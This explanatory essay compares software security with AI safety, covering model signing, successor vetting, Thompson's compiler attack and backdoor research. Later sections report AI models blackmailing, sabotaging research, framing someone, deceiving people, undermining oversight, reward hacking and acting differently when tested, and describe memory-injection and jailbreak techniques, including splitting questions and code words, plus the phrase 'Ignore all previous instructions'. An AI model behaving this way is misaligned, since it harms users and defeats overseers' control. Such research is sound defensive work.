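A model's weights are a file, so signatures work on them just as they do on a kernel. Signatures are useful because models are what Google (2025) describes as "an uninspectable collection of weights", which an attacker can tamper with to considerable effect. If someone swapped a few weights in a downloaded model, a reader would not notice, but the hash would change.

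The main tool for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the program, which signs and verifies models of any format and size. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains the procedure. The program hashes every file in the model's folder and lists each path with its hash in a manifest, which the publisher signs. A user who downloads the model recomputes the hashes and checks the signature.

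By June 2025 the project had a specification, and OpenSSF (2025) thanked contributors at Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and other companies. Publishers can sign with an ordinary key pair, with a certificate, or through Sigstore, a service that lets them avoid managing long-lived keys. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* also describes support for keys held in a hardware device. OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that deploys it, so the file has to be transferred between them.

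Sharif's Internet-Draft, a working document with no standing as a standard, proposes that developers also sign a record of the training data, bind a signing key to each running copy of the model, and sign every output. The draft expressly leaves out any method of verifying behaviour.

Attestation transfers in the same way. If a server's security chip records the hash of the weights along with the hash of the kernel, a hospital can check that the model answering its questions is the one it evaluated. The conclusion is as strong as it is for the phone, because the weights are a file on an ordinary computer. It is useful because an evaluation covers one set of weights, and a signature lets every user confirm that they have that set.

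A model file's signature is no longer valid once anybody changes the file. Developers often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights to shorter numbers to save memory. This changes almost every byte, even if the model behaves nearly as before. The developer can sign the quantised file, but the new signature does not show that the old evaluation still applies. A newly trained successor differs even more from any model that people have checked.

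### A model that vets its successor

Developers already use models to make other models. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, note that models write training data, filter it, label which answers people would prefer, and judge outputs. It is tempting to see a chain of trust in this, and to argue as follows:

1. People examined the first model closely and found it trustworthy.
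2. A trustworthy model approves a successor only if the successor is trustworthy.
3. Therefore every later model in the line is trustworthy, even if people can no longer examine it themselves.

This argument has the same form as the one for secure boot, and it would be just as sound if its second premise were true. The bootloader can satisfy its version of that premise because people at the phone's maker judged the kernel before signing it. The bootloader only has to check that the bytes are the ones they signed, which requires no understanding of kernels. A model that vets its successor has no earlier judgment to confirm, so it has to make its own, perhaps about a system more capable than itself.

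A signature check covers every bit of the file and gives the same answer each time, whereas a judgement about a successor's behaviour depends on a sample of what it does. If the successor does something dangerous on one prompt in a million, and its predecessor tries 100,000 prompts at random, the chance of seeing the dangerous behaviour at least once is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

These differences are critical disanalogies, because the guarantee of secure boot depends on an exact check of a decision that someone has already made.

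Small error rates add up over a long line. Suppose each of ten new generations comes out of training with one serious fault. Its predecessor has a 2% chance of missing the fault, and developers repair whatever it finds. The chance that all ten vettings succeed is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817

so there is about an 18% chance that at least one faulty model gets approved. If only one new model in five had a serious fault to begin with, the figure would be about 4%.

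The tenth model's risk depends on what a faulty model does to its successors. If a fault neither spreads nor impairs vetting, the tenth model carries only the 2% risk from its own vetting. If a faulty model passes its fault on, or approves any successor that shares it, one early miss compromises every later generation, and the tenth model's risk is the full 18%. Reducing that to 1% would require each vetting to miss only about one fault in a thousand.

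A second vetter that also missed 2% of faults, independently of the first, would cut the miss rate to 0.04% and the risk over ten generations to about 0.4%. But independence is hard to arrange, because models trained on similar data may well miss similar faults. The 2% is also a rate for ordinary faults, so, like the checksum's error rate, it would be of little use if a successor were trying to pass the vetting.

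There is a reasonable case for using models as extra inspectors, but not for letting their approval replace an examination from outside the chain. Research on compilers, backdoors and training data bears on how much any inspector can find and whether faults spread.

### Thompson's compiler

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a fault that one compiler can pass intact to the next. The compiler for the language C is itself written in C, so programmers build a new compiler by running its source code through the old one.

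His harmless example is the symbol `\v`, which stands for a vertical tab. The old compiler does not recognise it, so a programmer writes in the compiler's source that `\v` means character number 11, and compiles that. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v` itself. The number no longer appears in the source, but every new compiler gets it from the compiler that built it. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen".

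The attack uses the same trick:

1. Thompson adds code to the compiler that recognises the source of the Unix login program and compiles it wrongly, so that it also accepts a password Thompson knows.
2. He adds a second piece of code, which recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both pieces into the result.
3. He compiles this once, installs the result as the official compiler, and deletes both pieces from the source.

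Anyone who now reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. But every compiler built from that clean source still contains both pieces, and every login program it compiles lets Thompson in. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code. Signing doesn't help either, because a maker unaware of the attack would sign the infected compiler, and secure boot would load the programs it built.

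An AI model built by an untrusted system may have faults even if the inputs were clean. An earlier model that writes the training data or runs the training plays the same role as the compiler in Thompson's lecture. But the lecture does not show that a model's faults would spread in the same way. Thompson's code copied itself exactly, by a deterministic process, whereas a model influences its successor through many small adjustments to weights. Experiments are needed to find out whether faults survive that process.

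Compilers also have a remedy that models lack. Thompson's attack can be countered with a technique that David A. Wheeler named diverse double-compiling. A programmer compiles the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the original compiler is trustworthy, the final file should match its binary bit for bit. If two unrelated models each wrote training data for a successor, the successors' weights would differ even if both models were trustworthy.

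### Backdoors that an inspector cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell a service that slightly changes any customer's details, perhaps the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan. It also wants the backdoor to stay hidden whatever tests the bank runs.

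One construction hides a signature checker inside the model. The checker changes the model's answer when the least significant digits of the input contain a valid signature. Secure boot also relies on signatures being hard to forge, but here that property protects the attacker. Since only the company can sign, the bank could query the model for years without finding an input on which its answer differs from that of a model without the checker. The bank could even see some successful triggers and still be unable to make a new one.

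An examiner who reads the weights might notice a signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give two more constructions for simpler models in which some weights are random numbers that training never adjusts. In both, the company runs the prescribed training algorithm on the bank's own data and tampers only with those random numbers.

| Model with the backdoor | What the examiner may use | The backdoor is undetectable if |
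|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers to queries | nobody can forge the signatures |
| Random Fourier features | The weights and the training data | certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard |
| Random network with one hidden layer | The weights and the training data | it is hard to find a planted clique, a hidden group of points that are all connected to one another in a random network |

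"Undetectable" here means no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered model from an untampered one. The result depends on the assumptions in the last column, but cryptographers take all three seriously.

This rules out a general inspection method that could certify any model as free of backdoors, regardless of who trained it. It does not show that backdoors are common, or that an honest developer's model might acquire one by accident. The proofs that hold even when the examiner can read the weights cover only simple networks, not language models.

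Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a weaker attacker, who can plant a backdoor only through the labels on poisoned training examples, cannot hide it as well. The model has to learn the trigger from those examples, so a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko found this pattern in experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret key was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The defender still has to get examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part.

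A predecessor that runs its successor's training is closer to the dishonest company, because it can control the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers instead and demand a proof that the trainer followed the algorithm. This would take considerably more computation than ordinary training, and it would help only a client who already knows exactly which algorithm to ask for.

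"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" considers two remedies that need no proof. The first is a little further training, but the signature-based backdoors can be built to survive it. The second is adding random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing. This can disrupt a trigger, but only if the defender knows how large a change the trigger makes. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can design around it.

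### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the experiment. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls continued lists of numbers. Cloud's team removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers deliberately made misaligned also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations.

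Gisler and colleagues tried the same thing with ordinary sentences. Their teachers paraphrased sentences about unrelated subjects, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. A teacher that preferred dolphins still raised its student's preference for them by 19.1 points. When the teacher faithfully paraphrased insults to dolphins, the preference rose by 18.1 points. The effect varied a lot between animals. The preference for eagles rose by 11.1 points, those for wolves and elephants rose by less than 3, and the preference for owls showed no statistically significant gain.

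Researchers disputed how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only when they trained a small set of additional weights, a method called LoRA, rather than the whole model. Feng and colleagues found the same contrast with about 26,000 examples. A fully trained student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, against 87% for a student with the smallest LoRA. But with 500,000 examples, full training also transmitted the preference strongly. This is good evidence that the effect is not just an artefact of LoRA, and it means that a dataset that looks safe in a small trial can be unsafe at full scale.

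Searching the data for the trait has worked only partly. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, stopped teachers from using whichever characters a trait had made too common. In 102 of 192 cases, another character then became too common. When they banned all digits, a snail-loving teacher wrote "Snail", and when they banned that word, it wrote fragments of it. Their widest ban cut how much of the trait a student learned to about a quarter. Changing the small part of the teacher's network that wrote the trait into its output cut that amount by half.

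In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) instead estimated how much each training example contributed to the trait, regardless of its content. In one model, removing the highest-ranked examples eliminated a preference for dogs, but the same method was less effective against a preference for elephants. In another model, ranking whole examples hardly worked. More encouragingly, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and prevents the transfer without harming the student's performance, in tests on one model with animal preferences.

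Reading the training data cannot show that the data is safe, at least for now. Testing the student model is a better check, since anyone can ask it for its favourite animal, but the tester has to know what to ask and under what conditions. Nief and colleagues trained students with one standard opening instruction. One set of students named the wolf 50.4% of the time when tested with that instruction, but only 12.9% of the time without it.

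These results make the 18% case in the ten-generation example more realistic, because they show that a model's traits can survive in data that passes inspection. The effect could carry good traits too, but it is too erratic to rely on. It is also strongest when the teacher and student come from the same original model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen model families in either direction, although Feng and colleagues found some weak transfer between different models. A developer who wants data from a trusted predecessor may therefore be safer with one from another family.

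Signatures can help with that choice. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and evaluating the model that wrote it. A signed record of the kind Sharif proposes could establish which model wrote a dataset, but it couldn't show what a model would learn from it.

### Agents that change after approval

Even perfect vetting would cover an agent only as it was when vetted. Many agents now keep a memory, a store of text that the runtime adds to later prompts. Text in memory can change an agent's behaviour without changing its weights or code.

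In one of the eleven attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, hidden instructions in a web page or document got ChatGPT's Mac app to save a malicious entry in its Memories feature. In every later conversation, the app read the entry and leaked the user's messages by loading an invisible image whose address contained them. Attestation would not have detected the attack, because the app and the model were exactly the ones OpenAI had released.

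Secure boot has always had this limit, since it checks a phone's programs but not its owner's notes. The limit matters more for an agent, because its memory is meant to change what it does, whereas a note on a phone does not usually change what the operating system does. The runtime could include a hash of the memory in its attestation, but the hash would change whenever the agent learned something, and nobody would have an approved value to compare it with.

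Ordinary code can still control who writes to the memory. If Dana tells her agent that she prefers morning trains, the runtime can save that with a label showing it came from her. It can wait for Dana's confirmation before saving anything the agent inferred from a stranger's web page, though the agent may then learn less on its own.

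## Testing and patching behaviour that was learned

When somebody finds a flaw in a phone's signed kernel, the maker fixes the code, signs the new version and sends it to every phone. AI developers also fix faults after release, usually by training the model further, and people often call this patching too.

### What a software patch changes

The median function that Abadi and colleagues attacked copied a list into a buffer without checking that it would fit. Two added lines would fix it:

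```
if (length > MAX_LENGTH)
    return ERROR;
```

A reviewer can compare the old and new versions and see that only over-long lists are treated differently. She can also look up every call to the function to find out which parts of the program the change might affect. The bug stays fixed unless someone alters the code, and programmers usually add a regression test that feeds the function an over-long list whenever anyone changes the program.

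A software patch can break another part of the program that relied on the old behaviour, and it does not fix the same mistake in other functions. But an engineer who notices a new problem can trace it back to the lines that caused it.

A developer who retrains a model has no faulty line of code to change. Retraining adjusts weights that the model also uses for unrelated prompts, so changing its answers to one kind of prompt can change its answers to others. Comparing the old and new weights gives a long list of small numerical differences that nobody can interpret. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that it often remains unclear what has changed when a developer releases an updated model.

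Tools for comparing versions of a model help only partly. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two of them on a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. Both tools detected a real side effect of the training, shorter and less detailed answers, but neither detected the assumption.

Predicting the side effects beforehand is also hard. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained copies of four models to follow one value each, drawn from the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. They then measured how far each copy had moved on the other values. If a model scores *a* on some value before training and *a′* afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1, the effect is

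(*a′* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) if the score rises, and (*a′* − *a*)/*a* if it falls.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5, because it closes half of the gap to 1. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5. Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects from information available before training. Predictions based on the values' written descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the actual effects, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The best method, which compared the model's internal activity when it applied each value, reached 0.45. So a description of what an update is meant to teach is almost no help in predicting which other values it will shift.

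### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example of an update with unexpected effects is a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), they discovered it by accident. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in their controls, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational, so the effect depended on the context of the insecure code.

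Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate models on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They tested the models with 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned behaviour. When one prompt asked for ten ideas for making money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

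Models trained on any of the sets of wrong advice became broadly misaligned, while models trained on correct advice did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Rewarding wrong answers through reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score and no examples to copy, also caused broad misalignment. The effect was milder in a setting closer to ordinary development, where models learned to cheat on real coding tasks. Those models deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often, but they did not become broadly misaligned.

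The size of the effect varies widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) classed 26.8% of answers as misaligned after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice, based on 1,344 answers from each of the three models. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary chat, and only one of six models showed a significant effect, at 18%. *Position* (2026) reports rates of 4.5% and 5.9% among coherent answers after training on harmless data about people's tastes.

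These figures are hard to compare because they come from different questions and graders. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual measure is sensitive to both. They also found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. The percentages are poor estimates of the risk from an ordinary update, but the finding that narrow training can change unrelated behaviour has held up in many settings.

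Emergent misalignment initially seemed easy to repair. Wang and colleagues eliminated it in the model trained on insecure code by training that model on about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a repair would last. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Only 40 safe examples seemed to fix the model, and the second round of risky advice seemed to have no effect, as if the repair were permanent. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the repaired model could become misaligned again. This result removed the evidence that the repair was permanent, although retraining on risky advice is a harsh test, since a programmer can also undo a software patch on purpose.

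Most of these experiments used deliberately bad examples, whereas a developer repairing a model uses good ones. The experiments show that the effects of training spread, which could be an advantage if the training is good.

### Repairs that reach cases nobody listed

The two lines added to the median function protect only that function. If programmers made the same mistake in ten other places, someone has to find and fix each one. Training can sometimes fix cases that nobody has found.

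*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Anthropic to patch learned behaviour. In fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime at an average rate of 22% across three tests. The researchers first tried the approach most like a software patch, training the model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the assistant always behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics reduced it to about 3%.

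They then tried a small set of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. The assistant in these conversations faces no dilemma itself and has no tools to misuse, yet this training worked as well as a set of near-copies 28 times as large. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment, whereas training on near-copies had improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour elsewhere. Patching in this way is therefore risky, because it could leave a fault in place that the developer can no longer detect. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19%.

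In an OpenAI paper, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, the new model scored higher on 44 of 53 independent evaluations and averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. In a separate run, the added conversations were only about health, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health. A software patch, by contrast, doesn't make unrelated programs safer. But the first model got significantly worse on three evaluations, so a beneficial update can also have unwanted effects.

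Good behaviour learned in training doesn't always carry over to new situations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment that trained one model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems and another on the same number about badly behaved ones. The first model did better on questions that resembled the documents, but the difference mostly disappeared in more realistic tests of chatbots and agents. The effect of an update also depends on what the model learned before it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on earlier. Developers therefore have to test each patch to find out how broadly it changes a model's behaviour.

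Anthropic's classifiers are the best evidence that a learned defence can improve against determined attackers. These separate models detect and block dangerous conversations, such as requests for help with chemical weapons. They learn from synthetic examples based on written rules about what is allowed, so they can catch attacks that nobody has listed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works for many dangerous questions. The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

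Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful question into harmless-looking pieces, for instance by scattering it through a computer program, and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model use code words, such as "food flavourings" for dangerous chemicals. In January 2026, Anthropic described a new version that evaluates each answer together with the question, since advice about food flavourings looks suspicious only next to the request that prompted it. This change alone more than halved the number of successful attacks. The final system also monitors the model's internal activity. Attackers made 198,000 attempts against it over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The system refused only 0.05% of harmless requests.

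*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that no attack on the new system got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. This is a narrow definition of success, because an attack that worked on seven of the questions would not contradict it.

### Six parallels with the history of security

Williams-King and colleagues see safety training as a repeat of security's cycle of attack and patch. They predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers adopted more principled designs, and supported this with six parallels, which vary in strength.

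The parallel between prompt injection and memory corruption is accurate as a description, since untrusted input can act as a command in both. Williams-King and colleagues point out that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" worked on OpenAI's models for 22 months. But the remedy they draw from the parallel, a strict boundary between instructions and data, relies on a parser or processor that a model doesn't have.

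They also compare the search for jailbreaks to the search for zero-day exploits, attacks that the defender has never seen. They argue that in both cases attacks take much less effort than defences. This was true of jailbreaks when they wrote, and bloggers kept lists of working ones. But this can change, and the 1,700 hours spent on Anthropic's new classifiers suggest that it has for at least one kind of attack. Ordinary software also has an advantage in patching. Android's old code became safer over the years because each repaired bug stayed repaired. A model that developers keep retraining has no old code in this sense, so its faults need not decline in the same way.

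The paper's next parallel is with the internet's routing system, where security was also added late. Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach, and the original protocol has no way to check these announcements. Replacing it would be very expensive, whereas a developer can change how it trains its next model without anyone else's agreement. Developers already try to teach good behaviour earlier in training, with the mixed results described above. One of the paper's examples of late safety training is also weak. A small OpenAI model refused to say what tools would cut down a stop sign, but answered when the question was in base64. The decoded answer was mostly nonsense, so the model gave away nothing useful even though it failed to refuse.

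The routing system is also a parallel for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. A dishonest network can attract other people's traffic by announcing a short route that doesn't exist, so engineers add digital signatures to make routes harder to forge. In the paper's AI example, OpenAI's o1-preview was taking part in a hacking exercise when the target computer failed to start. The model found the software that controlled the target and used it to start the computer. The parallel is a good reason to check results, but it doesn't provide a way to check them, because no signature could have shown whether this was a legitimate solution to the exercise.

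Some malware hides its behaviour when it detects that it is running in an analyst's virtual machine. AI models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, as Anthropic acknowledges. The security advice not to rely only on results from a test environment therefore applies to AI models too.

Williams-King and colleagues use the last parallel to argue that formal methods are essential where failure would be catastrophic. They cite a NASA program of 400,000 lines with 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines, or about four bugs in total. At the rate they give for average professional code, a program that size would have 6,000 to 20,000. But NASA spent about $30 million a year on the program, and the paper doesn't specify how much of the improvement came from formal methods. The example is therefore better evidence for spending heavily on quality than for using formal methods.

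### What a passed test shows

A tester who reads the code of the recruitment website can see that it handles "Okafor" and "Adeyemi" identically, so if one search works, the other almost certainly will too. The code also shows why "O'Brien" needs a separate test. Nobody can yet sort prompts into groups like this by reading a model's weights, so it is harder to tell from one correct answer whether the next will be correct.

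*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how much a single correct answer can overstate a model's reliability. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Questions in a family need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

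If a model answers a question correctly in *c* of its six attempts, the estimated chance that four attempts would all be correct is

C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. For five correct attempts out of six, this is 5/15, or one third. A family's score is the product of the scores of its four questions. Suppose a model answers three questions perfectly and gets the fourth right five times out of six. Its single-try accuracy for the family is 23/24, or 95.8%, but its chance of getting all 16 answers right is only 33%.

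| Model | Correct on a single try | At least one of 16 answers correct | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Some drop is inevitable when a test requires 16 correct answers in a row. If each answer independently had a 97.8% chance of being right, GPT-6.2 Astra would pass about 70% of the families. It passed 92.4% because its errors clustered on a few questions it nearly always got wrong.

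The results across variants matter more for judging a repair. A model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the other three in its family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three combined, so a developer who tested only those three would have missed most of the failures.

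Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. About three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, which have little to do with safety. But if a slight change to a question about mugs can turn a right answer into a wrong one, a safety test that uses one wording is weak evidence of how a model will respond to other wordings.

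The test also has to resemble how people will use the model. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that safety training relies on good behaviour carrying over to real situations and to models connected to tools. Kutasov and colleagues found a failure of this kind in Claude 4, whose safety training consisted mostly of chats without tools. That had been enough for earlier chatbots but not for agents.

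Learning theory can show how much testing a firmer conclusion would need. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, treat good behaviour as a large collection of requirements. A self-driving car, for example, should stop fully at stop signs and avoid sudden hazards. Each requirement has its own measure of failure and an acceptable limit. A model's penalty on a requirement is zero if it stays within the limit, and otherwise the square of the excess, up to a maximum of 1. The question is how much higher the average penalty is on all requirements than on those used in training. To estimate this difference to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, their simplest method needs

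*N* = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² new requirements, with *k* = 1/ε tests of each.

It also needs the same number of tests on the training requirements. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 tests in total. Even then, the model could fail completely on one requirement in ten, because an average penalty of 0.1 is within the margin of error. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 350,000 new requirements. Another method in the paper needs fewer tests.

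The guarantee holds only if the requirements in the test are a random sample of those that matter. Attackers don't choose at random, so the guarantee is of little use against them. It also requires that the developer settled on the model before drawing the sample. If the model fails and the developer retrains it on those failures, the developer needs a fresh sample for the guarantee to hold. A programmer can keep using the same regression test for years, because it only has to show that one known bug hasn't come back.

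In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a long series of failures shows only that people with particular skills, tools and time didn't find one. The first generation of Anthropic's classifiers had a good red-teaming record before testers found two new kinds of attack. The second generation has a stronger record, which is a good reason to prefer it, but that record can't establish a limit on what a better attacker could do.

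### Why public scrutiny earns trust in cryptography

Cryptographers also trust systems that many people have tried and failed to break. Early AI defences did poorly by this standard. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences for image classifiers and broke six completely and a seventh partially. Williams-King and colleagues cite an estimate of some 9,000 papers on such attacks and defences, which have not produced a satisfactory long-term defence. Adaptive attacks on language models had similar success in 2025. Certified robustness does, however, give guarantees against very small changes to an input.

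In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier compared this situation to cryptography in the 1990s, when new defences were also often broken soon after publication. The science settled down as people came to understand attack and defence better, and Schneier expected machine learning to improve in the same way. He also warned that the analogy "only goes so far", because machine learning is much less mathematically sound than cryptography.

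The mathematics matters because it determines what a failed attack shows. As *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) explains, cryptographers usually prove that breaking a system is at least as hard as solving some simpler problem, and state the assumption that the simpler problem is hard, rather than proving outright that the system is secure. For example, a proof might show that anyone who could forge a certain signature could also solve a certain problem about lattices. Every failed attempt to solve the lattice problem is then evidence that the signature is secure, even if the people who tried had never heard of it.

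A stated assumption also lets cryptographers measure partial progress towards breaking a cipher. Trying every possible 128-bit key takes up to 2¹²⁸ attempts. If someone finds an attack that needs only 2¹⁰⁰, cryptographers call the cipher broken, although nobody could carry out the attack in practice. Users then have a warning and perhaps years to replace the cipher. Red-teaming a model gives no comparable measure. After 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak, nobody can tell how close the attackers came to finding one.

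Scrutiny of a cipher also accumulates because the cipher stays the same. People can attack a published algorithm for decades, and each failed attack adds to the evidence that it is secure. AI developers, however, replace or retrain their models every few months. They can reuse past attacks to test a new version, but an attack that failed on the old version may succeed on the new one.

Researchers have tried to give machine learning assumptions like those cryptography relies on. A 2019 paper proposes a randomised image classifier and proves that it is at least as hard to attack as a simpler one. But the assumption that the simpler classifier is hard to attack was new, so it lacked the long record of failed attacks that makes cryptography's standard assumptions believable.

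Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, transfers without any of this mathematics. It holds that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this to machine learning, recommending that researchers test a defence against attackers with full knowledge of the model. Any secret the defence relies on should be easy to replace. The rule works for learned models because it is about how to look for weaknesses, and a defence that depends on an attacker's ignorance is fragile in any field. Following it exposes more faults, but a defence that passes the test still lacks the assurance that a cipher gets from a well-studied assumption.

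Even strong cryptography usually fails through the software around it, and Schneier expected the same of machine learning. Researchers had made a plastic turtle that an image classifier mistook for a gun. An intruder who broke into the computer could get the same result more easily by swapping the labels "turtle" and "gun". This would work even if the classifier resisted every trick image. Engineers can fix the flaw that let the intruder in with an ordinary patch.

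## Whether AI safety has an adversary

The security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail. An engineer who has it worries about swapped labels as well as trick images. Schneier (2008), in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, illustrated it with a toy ant farm that came without ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card, and the company posted the ants there. A friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to any address he put on the card.

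Security engineers plan for adversaries because people are trying to defeat their work. Some AI researchers want to take the same approach to alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Others object that alignment has no such adversary.

### Blocking attacks and removing assumptions

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, splits the security mindset into an easier and a harder part. The easier part, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is to imagine attacks and block each one. The harder part is to notice which assumptions a system's safety depends on and redesign the system to need fewer of them.

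His main example is a website's password file. An ordinary paranoid encrypts the file in case someone steals it, and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. But the site has to decrypt the file whenever it checks a password, so an attacker might trick it into decrypting the file for them. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a number that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. At each login, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash, so its security no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

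Hiding more keys would help much less than it seems to. If an attacker had an independent one in ten chance of finding each of seven keys, he would find them all one time in ten million. But a bug that exposes the whole disk exposes every key. If the chance of such a bug is 1%, the risk that he finds them all is at least 1%, however many keys there are.

Yudkowsky wants the same approach for advanced AI. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to gain power dangerously fast while running overnight, he replied that its safety shouldn't depend on that guess. The system could measure its own improvement and, after a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer approved. This removes the assumption about speed but assumes that the system measures its improvement correctly.

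*Security Mindset*, a post by someone with more than twenty years in computer security, describes an organisation's website that the author tested every year. Each time, the author reported the same flaw, which let an attacker put code into a web page. The organisation kept writing filters against the latest attack instead of fixing the flaw by encoding visitors' text so that browsers would not run it. The author eventually found ways to make about 80% of web vulnerabilities impossible for a developer to introduce, often by taking dangerous functions away from programmers, but concedes that most AI research probably couldn't work under such limits.

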